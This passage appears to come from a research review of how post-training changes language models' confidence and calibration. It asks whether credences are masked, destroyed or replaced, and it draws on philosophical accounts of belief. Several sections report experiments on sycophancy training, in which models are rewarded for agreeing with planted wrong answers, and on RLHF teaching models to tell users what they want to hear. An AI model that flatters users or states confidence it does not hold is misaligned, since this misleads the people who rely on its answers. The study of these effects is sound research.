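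*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counts the errors that models make with high confidence after each stage of training. In the models built with Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, instruction tuning raised the number of these errors from 63 to 258, while answers stayed about the same length throughout. DPO and RLVR then increased the number further, and the paper reports growth of up to 13.7 times. The relative increases are large, but instruction tuning raised the rate of confident errors only from 0.28% to 1.16%.

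### Training towards flattery

A reward that favours agreement over truth might be expected to do the most harm. Sahoo tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026). The training prompts contained a planted wrong answer. The model gained 1 point for agreeing with it, lost 1 for contradicting it and gained 0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 more for words that express certainty. For comparison, Sahoo trained a second copy with log loss on 3,000 factual questions and their correct answers.

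On 1,000 MMLU questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 for the copy trained on correct answers and 0.103 for the copy trained to flatter. The last figure was not significantly different from either of the others (p = 0.38 and p = 0.41). The largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of answers rose from 0.199 to 0.223, but the uncertainty around these figures is large. The experiment found no collapse, despite the paper's title, but it can't rule out a moderate effect, since the 95% interval for the flattering model's ECE runs from 0.082 to 0.135.

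The penalty in this experiment was β = 0.1, so at the optimum a two-point reward gap between agreeing and contradicting would multiply the weight of agreement by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, and the model would agree with virtually anything. After 750 training steps it was probably far from that optimum. Sahoo mentions that before training the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and suggests that earlier instruction tuning had made it resistant. But Sahoo also calls the starting model "pretrained", which is hard to reconcile with earlier instruction tuning.

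The result might have been small even with more training, because the test questions didn't include answers suggested by a user. A model could learn to agree with whatever a user suggests without changing its probabilities on ordinary questions. Asking the same questions with and without a user's wrong suggestion would be a better test of whether flattery changes a model's probabilities.

### Damage or category error

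The most common interpretation of these experiments is that post-training damaged the model's probabilities. The base model's probabilities were a fairly good guide to which answers might be wrong, and post-training made them less reliable.

Wagner and Abend think that researchers who talk this way are making a category error. They argue that a post-trained model should always give its best guess, so the probability of that guess should exceed its chance of being right. They write that the probability of a response and the probability that it is correct "were never supposed to coincide". They take the widespread finding of overconfidence as evidence for their account. They also suggest that the loss of variety in post-trained models' responses, which many researchers regard as another defect, may be optimal for a model whose job is to predict the best answer.

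Both sides expect overconfidence, so it can't settle this alone, but we could look at how far the probabilities have moved. If a model gave its best guess a probability of 1 on every question, its ECE would equal its error rate. With the chat template, the larger Gemma model came close to this, with an ECE of 0.245 and an error rate of 0.255. The larger Llama model was only about halfway there, with an ECE of 0.109 and an error rate of 0.207. (The paper reports using the probabilities of all four options, but the smallest Gemma model's Brier score of 0.416 is too high for that at 58% accuracy, so the figures seem to cover only the chosen answer.) Wagner and Abend could attribute Llama's result to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which stops the probabilities from reaching 1. The comparison is therefore compatible with their account but doesn't support it over the alternative.

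Instruction tuning is a harder case for them. When the example responses are correct answers, log loss rewards a model for matching the chance that its best guess is what the expert wrote, which is the same as the chance that the guess is right, rather than for putting all its probability on that guess. Here the two distributions were supposed to coincide, so the rise in Llama's ECE from 0.023 to about 0.07 after training with log loss alone looks like a real failure to generalise.

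Wagner and Abend partially reply that a model trained with log loss on other people's predictions should learn to make predictions too. Some example responses come from other language models, which give a best guess even when it is wrong. If that guess is easy to predict, log loss rewards the new model for assigning it a probability near 1. This reply fits a study by Zhu and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, that named synthetic data as one of the main causes of miscalibration. To test the reply, researchers could train two copies of a base model on the same questions, one with verified answers and one with another model's unverified guesses. On Wagner and Abend's account, only the second copy should become overconfident on new questions of the same kind.

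If post-training had only taught models to give their best guess, their stated confidence should have stayed as well calibrated as before, because on Wagner and Abend's account the best answer to a request for a probability is the model's real estimate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured stated confidence, by asking the models about each of the four options in turn. The table shows average ECE over the six models. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because three-quarters of the options were wrong.

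| Measure of confidence | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

With the chat template, every model did worse than its base version on all three measures. The first row is weak evidence against Wagner and Abend, because "True" is also a response, and a model might always answer with its best guess. The other two rows are stronger evidence. Wagner and Abend attribute the shortcomings in current models' stated probabilities to the models' reasoning or knowledge, but these models became more accurate on the exam while their stated confidence got worse, so a loss of knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

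The RLHF formula applies to every response, including one that states a number. Suppose a model would write "70%" with probability 0.8 and "90%" with probability 0.2, and raters give the more confident response one extra point. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.5, RLHF raises the probability of "90%" to 0.65. Asking the model for a probability avoids this distortion only if the reward favours accurate probabilities, and ordinary ratings may not.

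Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed post-trained models the same question and answer, with the answer in either the user's turn or the model's own. When the answer appeared to be the model's own, its stated percentage was on average 18 points higher, and its probability of "True" was 16 points higher. This should not affect a best guess about whether "Fincher" is right unless authorship is evidence. Authorship could be evidence, since a person who finds an answer in her own handwriting has some reason to think she once had grounds for it. But the researchers inserted all four options this way, including ones the model would never have chosen, and the models' confidence was less well calibrated for answers that appeared to be their own. The increase looks more like a bias than a sensible policy for choosing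 responses.

Wagner and Abend's account explains much of what reinforcement learning does to the probabilities of answers, but it doesn't explain all the effects of instruction tuning or the deterioration in stated confidence. A more direct test would change the reward for guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Kalai and colleagues' observation that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. Suppose the scoring rule in a prompt is instead 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

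Researchers could give this prompt to a base model and its post-trained version, using questions that each model gets right about 60% or 90% of the time. If post-training has only taught the model to give its best guess, the post-trained version should decline the 60% questions and still answer the 90% questions, even if it gave all its answers a probability of 0.99 under ordinary scoring. That explanation would be harder to defend if the model kept answering both groups, provided that it understood the scoring and could follow similar rules when the prompt stated the chances.

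## Whether post-training masks credences or destroys them

Suppose a base model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 after the question about Fincher, and its post-trained version gives 0.945. If the 0.70 was a credence, the post-trained model may still have it and simply say "Yes" more often than before. In that case, post-training has masked the credence. If the model no longer has the credence, post-training has destroyed it. The output is 0.945 either way, so it can't tell us which happened. (Both possibilities assume that the base model had a credence to begin with, which Hofweber and colleagues would deny.)

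### Criteria for masking and destruction

To test whether post-training masks credences or destroys them, we can ask whether researchers can recover the old probabilities from the post-trained model alone, how much information their method supplies, and whether the model still uses what they recover.

Researchers have to work from the post-trained model alone. The base model usually still exists, and running it again would return 0.70, but that result would not show what the post-trained model has kept.

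How researchers recover the base model's probabilities matters because a flexible method can produce those probabilities itself. Suppose they recover the probabilities for a thousand questions by applying one temperature to the post-trained model's outputs. A single number can't store a thousand probabilities, so the differences between the questions must have survived in those outputs. If the researchers instead retrain millions of weights, the new probabilities may come from the retraining.

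The last condition is that the number affects what the model does, as a person's credence affects whether she hedges or accepts a bet. If researchers can calculate 0.70 from a model's activations, but the number makes no difference to anything the model does, they have found at most a trace of an old credence.

Showing that information survived post-training is easier than showing that it was destroyed. Recovering the information with one method is enough to show that it survived, but if a method fails, another might still work.

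### Sharpening and shifts

Whether the original probabilities can be recovered depends on how post-training changed them. Suppose it multiplies the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], of every answer to a yes-or-no question by 2.5. A probability of 0.70 (log-odds 0.85) then becomes 0.893, and 0.90 (log-odds 2.20) becomes 0.996. A temperature of 2.5 divides the log-odds by 2.5, which restores the original probabilities exactly.

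Now suppose post-training adds a different amount to the log-odds on each question. The RLHF formula predicts this, because it adds the difference in reward between the two answers, divided by β, and that difference can vary from question to question. If training adds 2 on a question where the probability was 0.70, and 0.65 on one where it was 0.90, both probabilities become 0.945. No temperature, or any other rule that uses only the output, can turn the first back into 0.70 and the second back into 0.90.

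The difference could still exist inside the network. Its middle layers might compute 0.70 for one question and 0.90 for the other, and its last layers might add the shifts. So a model that gives two questions the same output has not necessarily lost its different credences for them.

Pure sharpening could also produce some of the measurements that look like evidence of loss. Ma and colleagues report that the variance of their model's confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 during RLVR. But multiplying the log-odds by 2.5 in the example above reduces the variance of the two probabilities from 0.01 to about 0.003, and a temperature can fully reverse that change. *The Alignment Paradox* reports that the number of high-confidence errors in the Tülu 3 models rose from 258 after instruction tuning to 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. Sharpening would increase this count without changing how the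 model's confidence ranks its answers, because it pushes more errors above any fixed threshold.

### Repairs that leave the weights unchanged

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried the simplest repair, changing the temperature, on a model trained with RLHF from one of their own base models. The model was badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. The same temperature worked for all three, which suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that changing the temperature can't fix.

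Adjusting the temperature after post-training can restore calibration without restoring the base model's probabilities. Suppose a base model gives half its answers a probability of 0.70 and the other half 0.90, and is right at those rates. After post-training, it gives the same answers but assigns 0.97 to every one. A temperature of 2.5 turns each 0.97 into 0.80. Since 80% of the answers are right, the expected calibration error is now zero, but the probabilities still don't distinguish the two halves. Kadavath and colleagues plotted calibration over a range of probabilities, so their model did not give every answer the same probability. However, they did not compare its adjusted probabilities with the base model's on individual questions.

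Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, choose a post-trained model's temperature without using the correct answers. They give the same questions to a base model and the post-trained model, then pick the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. For a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, this lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) over the 57 subjects of MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086. A temperature fitted to correct answers did slightly worse, at 0.097.

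Some of the remaining error is probably noise. Many of the subjects have fewer than 200 test questions, and the researchers divided these into ten groups by confidence. If a group contains 20 answers that each have an 80% chance of being right, the share of right answers will typically differ from 80% by about 7 percentage points.

The method needs a base model only to choose the temperature, so the differences between questions still come from the post-trained model. The results are therefore good evidence that useful differences survive post-training, but weaker evidence that the method recovers the model's own earlier probabilities. Luo and colleagues also recalibrated GPT-4o, whose base version is not public, using the much smaller Gemma 3 base model. This reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070. But Gemma 3 contains no information about the probabilities GPT-4o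 gave before post-training, so the improvement doesn't show what GPT-4o's credences used to be.

Luo and colleagues also used the medical questions to test versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters after successive stages of post-training.

| Training so far | ECE before repair | ECE after repair | Brier score before repair | Brier score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
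| Instruction tuning and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| Instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO added about 0.10 to the ECE, but the repair removed almost all of this increase. The Brier scores are more informative because they reflect both calibration and how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. After the repair, all three versions had nearly the same Brier score. DPO and RLVR therefore seem to have sharpened the probabilities without losing much information about which answers were right, unless higher accuracy hid the loss.

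Adjusting the temperature can't change which answer a model favours. If the base model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and the post-trained model gives it 0.90, a higher temperature lowers the 0.90 towards 0.50 but never below it. Luo and colleagues prove that the best-fitting temperature for such a question is infinite, so they choose the temperature using only questions on which the two models favour the same answer. That restriction is sensible if the goal is calibration, but it excludes the questions on which post-training is most likely to have changed the model's credences.

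One temperature may not suit every question. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a separate temperature for each token, because RLHF affects calibration to varying degrees. They report calibration improvements of 10–50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. However, their method learns to choose temperatures from features of each token, so it adds much more information than a single number would. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that the pretrained model's probabilities survived in the outputs than success with a single temperature would be.

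Changing the temperature also has little effect on how much confidence models express in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models still preferred emphatic phrases to hedges at the highest temperatures. This is expected if the emphatic phrases were already more probable, because a higher temperature narrows the gap between two options without reversing their order. The paper also examined a model of human ratings, which scored plain statements at 4.0, emphatic ones at 0.8 and hedged ones at −1.9, so training with those scores would make hedges rarer.

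Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are biased towards answers that appear to be their own. Presenting an answer as the user's reduced the ECE of the models' stated percentages by 0.18 on average. The same weights can therefore produce better-calibrated numbers than they normally do, as one would expect if post-training had masked credences. But three-quarters of the answers in this test were wrong and the models were overconfident, so anything that lowered their confidence in all answers would have reduced the ECE. The improvement doesn't show that the models recovered the probabilities they gave individual answers before post-training.

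### Repair by retraining

A small amount of further training can also restore calibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) used log loss to train four post-trained models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. They tested the models on other questions from the same three datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in the training. For comparison, they fitted one temperature per model. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE).

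| Model | Familiar datasets: original | One temperature | Retraining | ARC-Challenge: original | One temperature | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Tülu), 8 billion parameters | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

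The temperature fitted on the familiar datasets worked well for Vicuna on ARC-Challenge but hardly helped OLMo 2. This suggests that post-training did not sharpen OLMo 2's probabilities by the same amount on every kind of question, unless its base version was already calibrated differently on the two sets. Retraining helped more than a temperature on the familiar datasets, and much more on ARC-Challenge for OLMo 2 and Mistral. It left the quality of the models' chat responses roughly unchanged.

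Retraining may have given the models new probabilities instead of recovering old ones. Since log loss on correct answers rewards calibration, even a model that had lost its old credences could learn to be calibrated again. But the models can't have learned most of the facts that ARC-Challenge tests from 3,000 questions. They probably already had the information about which answers were doubtful, and the training taught them to use it when choosing a letter.

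Researchers could test whether retraining recovers a model's old probabilities by comparing its answer probabilities on individual questions before post-training and after retraining, using questions that were not in the retraining data. Some similarity would be weak evidence of recovery, because any capable model tends to give lower probabilities to correct answers on hard questions. But if a retrained Llama's probabilities were much closer to those of its own base model than to those of an equally capable Mistral base model, this would suggest that some of Llama's old probabilities had returned.

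Sahoo's experiment on flattery shows why the flexibility of a repair matters. Sahoo adjusted the probabilities of the four options using a formula with 20 parameters, fitted to 200 questions with known answers. On 800 other questions, the flattering model's ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042. Sahoo interprets the remaining error as lasting harm from the training, because it was slightly above the 0.037 of the copy trained on correct answers. But the model with neither kind of training had an ECE of 0.060 after the same repair, so the comparison doesn't support this interpretation. The formula also raised the flattering model's accuracy from 54.3% to 57.3%, so it changed some of the answers as well as the model's confidence in them.

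Ma and colleagues trained stated confidence separately from the answer. They rewarded the model for stating confidence that matched the accuracy of its attempts, and kept this reward from affecting the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the average ECE on five sets of math problems fell from 0.435 to 0.128, and accuracy was similar to that of ordinary RLVR. As with other training of this kind, the stated numbers need not be credences the model already had.

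### Lost rankings

If post-training only sharpened the probabilities of yes-or-no answers, an answer that was more probable than another before post-training would still be more probable afterwards. Evidence that the order has changed would therefore count against the simplest form of masking, in which post-training only sharpens the probabilities.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) looked for such changes after training with log loss on example responses. It compared pairs of outputs and found that models often became more confident in the worse one, or less confident in the better one, although the quality of the outputs had not changed. The paper suggests that confidence can rise just because an output resembles the training data. This rise varies from question to question, like the shifts of 2 and 0.65 in the earlier example, so a single temperature can't undo it.

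The effect also depends on the training method and on where in the reasoning researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) tracked the token probabilities of reasoning models as they worked towards an answer. With reinforcement learning, confidence was a weak guide to correctness early on, but later it separated correct chains of reasoning from incorrect ones well. On-policy distillation trains a model on a teacher model's assessments of its responses. With this method, confidence was well calibrated at the start, but later in the reasoning it was higher in incorrect chains than in correct ones.

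The second model's confidence was still informative at the start of its reasoning, so its uninformative confidence at the end doesn't show that post-training destroyed its credences. The model could have lost the information as it reasoned, or kept it in a form that no longer affected the token probabilities. Researchers have to look at the activations to find out which happened.

### Probes before and after post-training

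Probes often find information in post-trained models that the models' answers don't show. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained probes on TriviaQA to predict whether two reasoning models' answers were correct. The probes were better calibrated than the models' stated confidence and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, including on other sets of factual questions. They worked best about 60–65% of the way through the network and generalised less well towards the output layers. This pattern fits masking, since it suggests that later layers partly obscure information carried by middle layers.

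*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. A probe applied at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, scored a correct forecast higher than an incorrect one about 76% of the time.

These probes show that information exists, but they are a poor guide to how confident the model is. In the forecasting study, two types of probe separated right from wrong forecasts equally well, but one was well calibrated and the other was persistently overconfident. Both read the same model, so the difference in calibration came from the probes. In the TriviaQA study, the probes still ranked answers usefully on mathematics problems, but their probabilities were no longer well calibrated. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) adds that a probe on activations can appear to improve on a model's outputs even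 when the activations contain no more information than the outputs about what the probe predicts.

Researchers need to compare the same probe before and after post-training to learn what post-training did. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this with Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. They averaged a model's activations on true statements and on false ones, and used the difference as a direction for truth. They tested each probe on one of six sets of statements after building it from the other five. The probes from the base Llama worked almost as well on the post-trained version as that version's own probes. Their accuracy was at most 2.3 percentage points lower, and on several sets it was higher.

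The researchers then added the base model's truth direction to the post-trained model's activations, or subtracted it. This switched the model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as using the post-trained model's own direction, so the model still used the base model's direction after post-training. The same method can also detect when a direction has changed. The post-trained Llama's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request they tested, but the base model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8%.

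This is the best evidence that something like belief survives post-training, but it concerns truth and falsehood, not degrees of confidence. The statements were simple and clearly true or false, such as claims about which country a city is in. A model could keep its truth direction while moving every doubtful statement further along it. To test whether credences survive, researchers would need to take statements to which the base model gave intermediate probabilities and check whether those at 0.70 and 0.90 still had different positions along that direction after post-training.

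Du and colleagues also looked for a mechanism inside the model that might explain the change in confidence. Earlier researchers had identified "entropy neurons", which make a model's output distribution sharper or flatter with little effect on the ranking of tokens, much as changing the temperature does. If post-training masked credences by adjusting these neurons, they should differ between the base and post-trained models. They were largely the same, so something else must cause the overconfidence.

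*Represented but misread* (2026) gives a clearer example of information that survives post-training but no longer reaches the answer as well, though the information is about authorship rather than truth. Probes trained on base models identified authorship from the activations at the text almost as well when applied to the post-trained models. But in four of the six model families, on at least one set of texts, even probes trained on the post-trained model identified authorship less well at the position where the answer forms. Finding the same pattern for degrees of confidence would support masking.

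### Recovered information and held credences

Even if a probe could recover the base model's 0.70 about Fincher from the post-trained model's activations, the post-trained model might not have a credence of 0.70. Suppose a woman's diary records that she was 70% sure of something ten years ago. If she has forgotten the entry and now feels certain, she no longer holds that opinion, even though anyone who reads the diary can recover it. Activations could likewise preserve old probabilities that are no longer the model's credences.

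A diary entry has some of the effects of a credence if the owner consults it whenever the subject comes up and acts on it. To test for such effects in a model, as the criterion of use requires, researchers who found a state that seemed to carry the 0.70 would have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changed too.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes probes trained to predict, from a model's activations, how the model would respond when asked to verify its answer and whether it would change that answer. Surface features of the questions and answers predicted both only slightly better than chance, so the probes weren't just detecting particular words or the length of the text. The activations therefore contain information related to what the model does next. But a probe can predict behaviour from a state that doesn't cause it, and the study doesn't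 show that the state dates from before post-training.

The evidence makes it unlikely that post-training completely destroys credences. Rescaling with a single temperature restores much of the lost calibration in several models, and the direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones survives and still affects answers. But nobody has shown that a post-trained model keeps its old degrees of confidence and acts on them, which is needed to establish that post-training masks credences.

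Post-training may also replace an old credence with a new one. The model's credence about Fincher would then have changed from 0.70 to 0.945. Similarly, a salesperson who says "definitely" to every customer may privately keep her doubts, which would be masking, or she may come to believe her own sales talk, which would be replacement.

Some evidence suggests that post-training replaces the base model's credences. When Du and colleagues copied internal states from a base model into its post-trained version, the information in them almost always took effect. Copying in the other direction often failed, so post-training seems to create new representations of facts while leaving the old ones usable. Replacement would also naturally explain cases where the two versions favour different answers. Suppose they disagree on a fifth of questions, and on those the base model is right 30% of the time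 and the post-trained model 55%. The post-trained model has learned something and shouldn't keep its old credences, so restoring the base model's confidence would make it underconfident.

Bets and penalties for wrong answers could help distinguish these possibilities. The table assumes that the base model had a credence of 0.70 that Fincher directed the film and that the post-trained model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.945. It uses the earlier scoring rule that penalises wrong answers, under which answering is worthwhile only if the model's credence in its answer is above 0.75.

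| What post-training did to the credence | Offer of a £1 ticket on Fincher for 80p | Question under the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Masked it | Declines | Says "I don't know" |
| Replaced it with a credence of 0.945 | Buys | Answers "Yes" |
| Destroyed it without replacing it | No stable pattern when the price or wording changes | No stable pattern when the penalty or wording changes |

A single choice would prove little, because post-training could also have taught the model to decline bets or to answer every question. Researchers would need to test many prices, penalties and propositions, and the results might vary by proposition. For example, post-training could replace a model's credences about medicine but only mask its doubts about a film, if the training examples included medical facts but nothing about the film.

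## What a state must do to count as a credence

A number can be well calibrated and concern the right proposition without being anyone's degree of belief. Hofweber and colleagues point out that people can learn about the world from a dictionary, and about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. If a language model that correctly names the capital of France knows the capital, as it is natural to say, then it also has a belief about it. But perhaps the model only carries the information, as the snow does, and only its users know what the capital is.

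### Truth as the aim of belief

Some philosophers doubt that a model's internal states represent the world. Hofweber and colleagues set this doubt aside and argue that a state can represent the world without being a belief. Someone who imagines that she is the head chef at a French restaurant represents herself as a chef, and her imagining isn't defective just because she isn't one. If she believed it, her belief would be defective simply because it was false, even if it made her more confident in the kitchen. Philosophers express this by saying that belief aims at truth, or that truth is its standard of correctness.

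On this view, a different standard applies to a base model's states. Developers train the network to predict text, so a state meets that standard if it improves the predictions. The network may build a model of the world for this purpose, but parts of that model could be false and still improve the predictions. Suppose most writers credited Tarantino with *Fight Club*. A state that represented him as the director would help the network predict what they wrote, so it would meet the standard of pretraining even though it is false. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models do not generally have beliefs. If they are right, these models have no degrees of belief about the world either.

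They describe three ways a model's states could come to aim at truth. Developers could reward truthful answers in post-training. They could connect the model to a camera, since perception has the function of showing things as they are. Or they could pretrain it on text they had selected because it was true, though text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

The argument from log loss suits base models best, and their probabilities are often well calibrated, but Hofweber and colleagues say these models have no beliefs. Post-trained models might have beliefs, but their probabilities are usually less well calibrated. Developers could avoid this mismatch by using log loss on text they had selected for its truth. The loss would reward calibration, and the selection would make truth the aim. Xiao and colleagues came close to this when they retrained models on correct answers.

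The argument also limits what the Minimal Assent Connection can show. Its formula gives a number for any language model, including base models, but by Hofweber and colleagues' own standards that number is a credence only if the model has beliefs.

### Truth, approval and prediction

Hofweber and colleagues' main example of training for truth is RLHF, but RLHF rewards whatever the raters approve of. A rater who thinks Tarantino directed *Fight Club* will mark down the correct answer. Wherever the raters are wrong, a state that tracks their opinions will earn more reward than one that tracks the facts. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this objection but don't resolve it. They add that a camera might also connect a model only to how things appear, and that philosophers raise the same worry about human perception.

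The comparison with perception doesn't fully answer the objection, because ratings also depend on features unrelated to truth, such as tone and length. Herrmann and Levinstein say in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that RLHF and similar methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear. RLVR is a stronger example because it doesn't reward a pleasing manner, but it covers only subjects with checkable answers. Training a model to do arithmetic correctly may not give it a state that aims at the truth about other subjects, such as who directed a film.

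Another difficulty for Hofweber and colleagues' account is that whether a network has beliefs can depend on why its developers chose the training text. Suppose two companies train identical networks on the same encyclopaedia and end up with identical weights, but one company chose the encyclopaedia because it was true and the other because it was cheap. On this account, the first network could have beliefs and the second might have none, although both would give the same answers by the same internal process. Philosophers who think that a thing's function depends on its history can accept this. A mentalist will find it harder to accept, because she wants credences to help explain what a model does, and the two networks behave identically.

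Pretraining itself might also produce states that aim at truth. Herrmann and Levinstein, like Millière and Buckner, argue that a network trained to predict text may do other things too. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but humans still track the truth in some domains, and a network might do the same because it helps to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues would reply that if a state is only a means to prediction, being false doesn't by itself make it defective.

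Biology suggests a problem with this reply, because something that exists as a means to an end can have a standard of its own. Animals have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors to reproduce, but a heart that doesn't pump is defective even in an animal with many offspring. Similarly, if pretraining kept a state because representing the facts correctly improved the network's predictions, then representing the facts correctly could be the state's function.

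Whether pretraining keeps states for that reason is partly an empirical question. To predict both well-informed and badly informed writers, a network might use one state for who directed the film and another for who the writer thinks directed it. If researchers found both states in a base model, the first would be a good candidate for a belief. If they found only states that tracked what different kinds of writer say, Hofweber and colleagues' conclusion would look much stronger.

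### Why aiming at truth calls for coherence

If credences aim at truth, there is an argument that they should obey the axioms of probability. The older Dutch book argument is that someone whose credences break the axioms will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, considers this a prudential reason to obey the axioms and looks for one that concerns truth. He starts from the idea that a full belief is either right or wrong, whereas a credence can be more or less accurate. A credence in a truth is more accurate the higher it is, and a credence in a falsehood is more accurate the lower it is.

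Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and also a credence of 0.6 that he did not. We can measure her inaccuracy by adding the Brier scores of the two credences. If Fincher directed the film, her penalty is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

If he did not, the two terms swap places and the penalty is again 0.52. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. She can therefore become more accurate without learning anything about the film.

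The same repair works for any credences a in a claim and b in its negation that don't add up to 1. Let e be the excess, a + b − 1, and subtract e/2 from each credence. If the claim is true, the penalty falls by

(1 − a)² + b² − (1 − a + e/2)² − (b − e/2)² = e(a + b − 1) − e²/2 = e²/2.

The saving is the same if the claim is false. In Joyce's example, credences of 0.6 and 0.2 are less accurate than 0.7 and 0.3 whatever the facts are. Here e is 0.2 and the saving is 0.02. He shows that, in general, for any credences that break the axioms, there are others that obey them and are more accurate in every possible world.

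The result depends on how one measures accuracy. The chapter *Scoring rules* objects that changing the exponent in the Brier score from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99 undoes the original argument. The example of 0.6 and 0.6 still works after such changes, but examples with three possibilities may not. Suppose exactly one of Fincher, Tarantino and Scott directed a film, and we cube the distances instead of squaring them. Credences of ⅓ in each man get a penalty of 0.370, whoever directed it. Credences of 0.4 in each, which add up to 1.2, get a lower penalty, 0.344.

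*Scoring rules* argues that it is circular to reject the cubic penalty for not being strictly proper, because the definition of strict propriety assumes that credences are probabilities. Separately, Maher argues in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of Joyce's axioms about measuring accuracy are implausible and that the proof fails without them.

Even if the proof succeeds, it shows only that credences should be probabilities if accuracy is what makes them good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* notes that both sides can accept this conditional. Hofweber and colleagues use it to distinguish between kinds of model. People learn from a world without contradictions, but a base model learns from text that is full of them, so it may give both a claim and its negation more than 0.5 without failing at its task. But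 if a model aims at truth, they argue, Joyce's argument applies to it just as it applies to us.

### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein offer another way to decide whether a state is a belief, one that doesn't depend on why developers chose the training text. They propose four criteria that a state can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They designed the criteria for internal representations, but we can also apply them to next-token probabilities.

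Accuracy means being right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs or, for credences, scoring well under a strictly proper scoring rule. It is a criterion because true beliefs should help to explain a model's success. The model doesn't have to be right about everything. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language starts with simple topics, such as whether it is raining, before harder ones such as monetary policy. Token probabilities do fairly well on accuracy, since capable models give most of their probability to the right answers on simple questions. But accuracy alone is weak evidence that these probabilities are credences because, as with probes, researchers can test it only on settled facts, where other properties may coincide with truth.

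To be coherent, credences should roughly obey the axioms of probability, stay the same when a claim is reworded, and extend to combinations of claims. A method that measures belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work when the two are joined by "and". The probabilities of the possible next tokens always add up to 1, but only because softmax forces them to, as it would in a network with random weights. The credences that researchers derive from these probabilities can change with paraphrase and negation, and nothing in the architecture prevents a model from giving "Yes" a higher probability when asked whether two claims are both true than when asked about one of them.

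Uniformity requires the same representation, read in the same way, for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein include it largely for practical reasons, because a method that works only for cities cannot reveal what a model believes about medicine. Asking a model "Is it the case that p?" and measuring its assent is uniform in form, since p can be any claim. But the resulting number may still reflect different things for different subjects, because writers' habits and the effects of post-training vary by subject.

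The final criterion, use, is that the model draws on the state in producing its output, as a believer draws on her beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model advising someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers could shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommended the newspaper, this would be evidence that it had been using the representation.

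Token probabilities do badly on this test. Suppose researchers intervened on a model's output and raised the probability of "Yes" after the question about Fincher from 0.70 to 0.95. The model would answer "Yes" more often, but in a new conversation it would recommend the same films as before to someone who wanted more by the director of *Fight Club*. Changing an internal representation of who directed the film might alter both answers. This failure matters more than the others because an accurate dictionary could do well on accuracy, coherence and uniformity, even though it doesn't use the information it contains.

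Savage's followers could reject the criterion of use because they don't require an internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require one, but they prefer to look inside language models because the models' behaviour is limited and it isn't clear that the models have preferences. The first reason has weakened since 2024 because developers now give models tools and long tasks, but the second remains.

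### Models trained on controlled text

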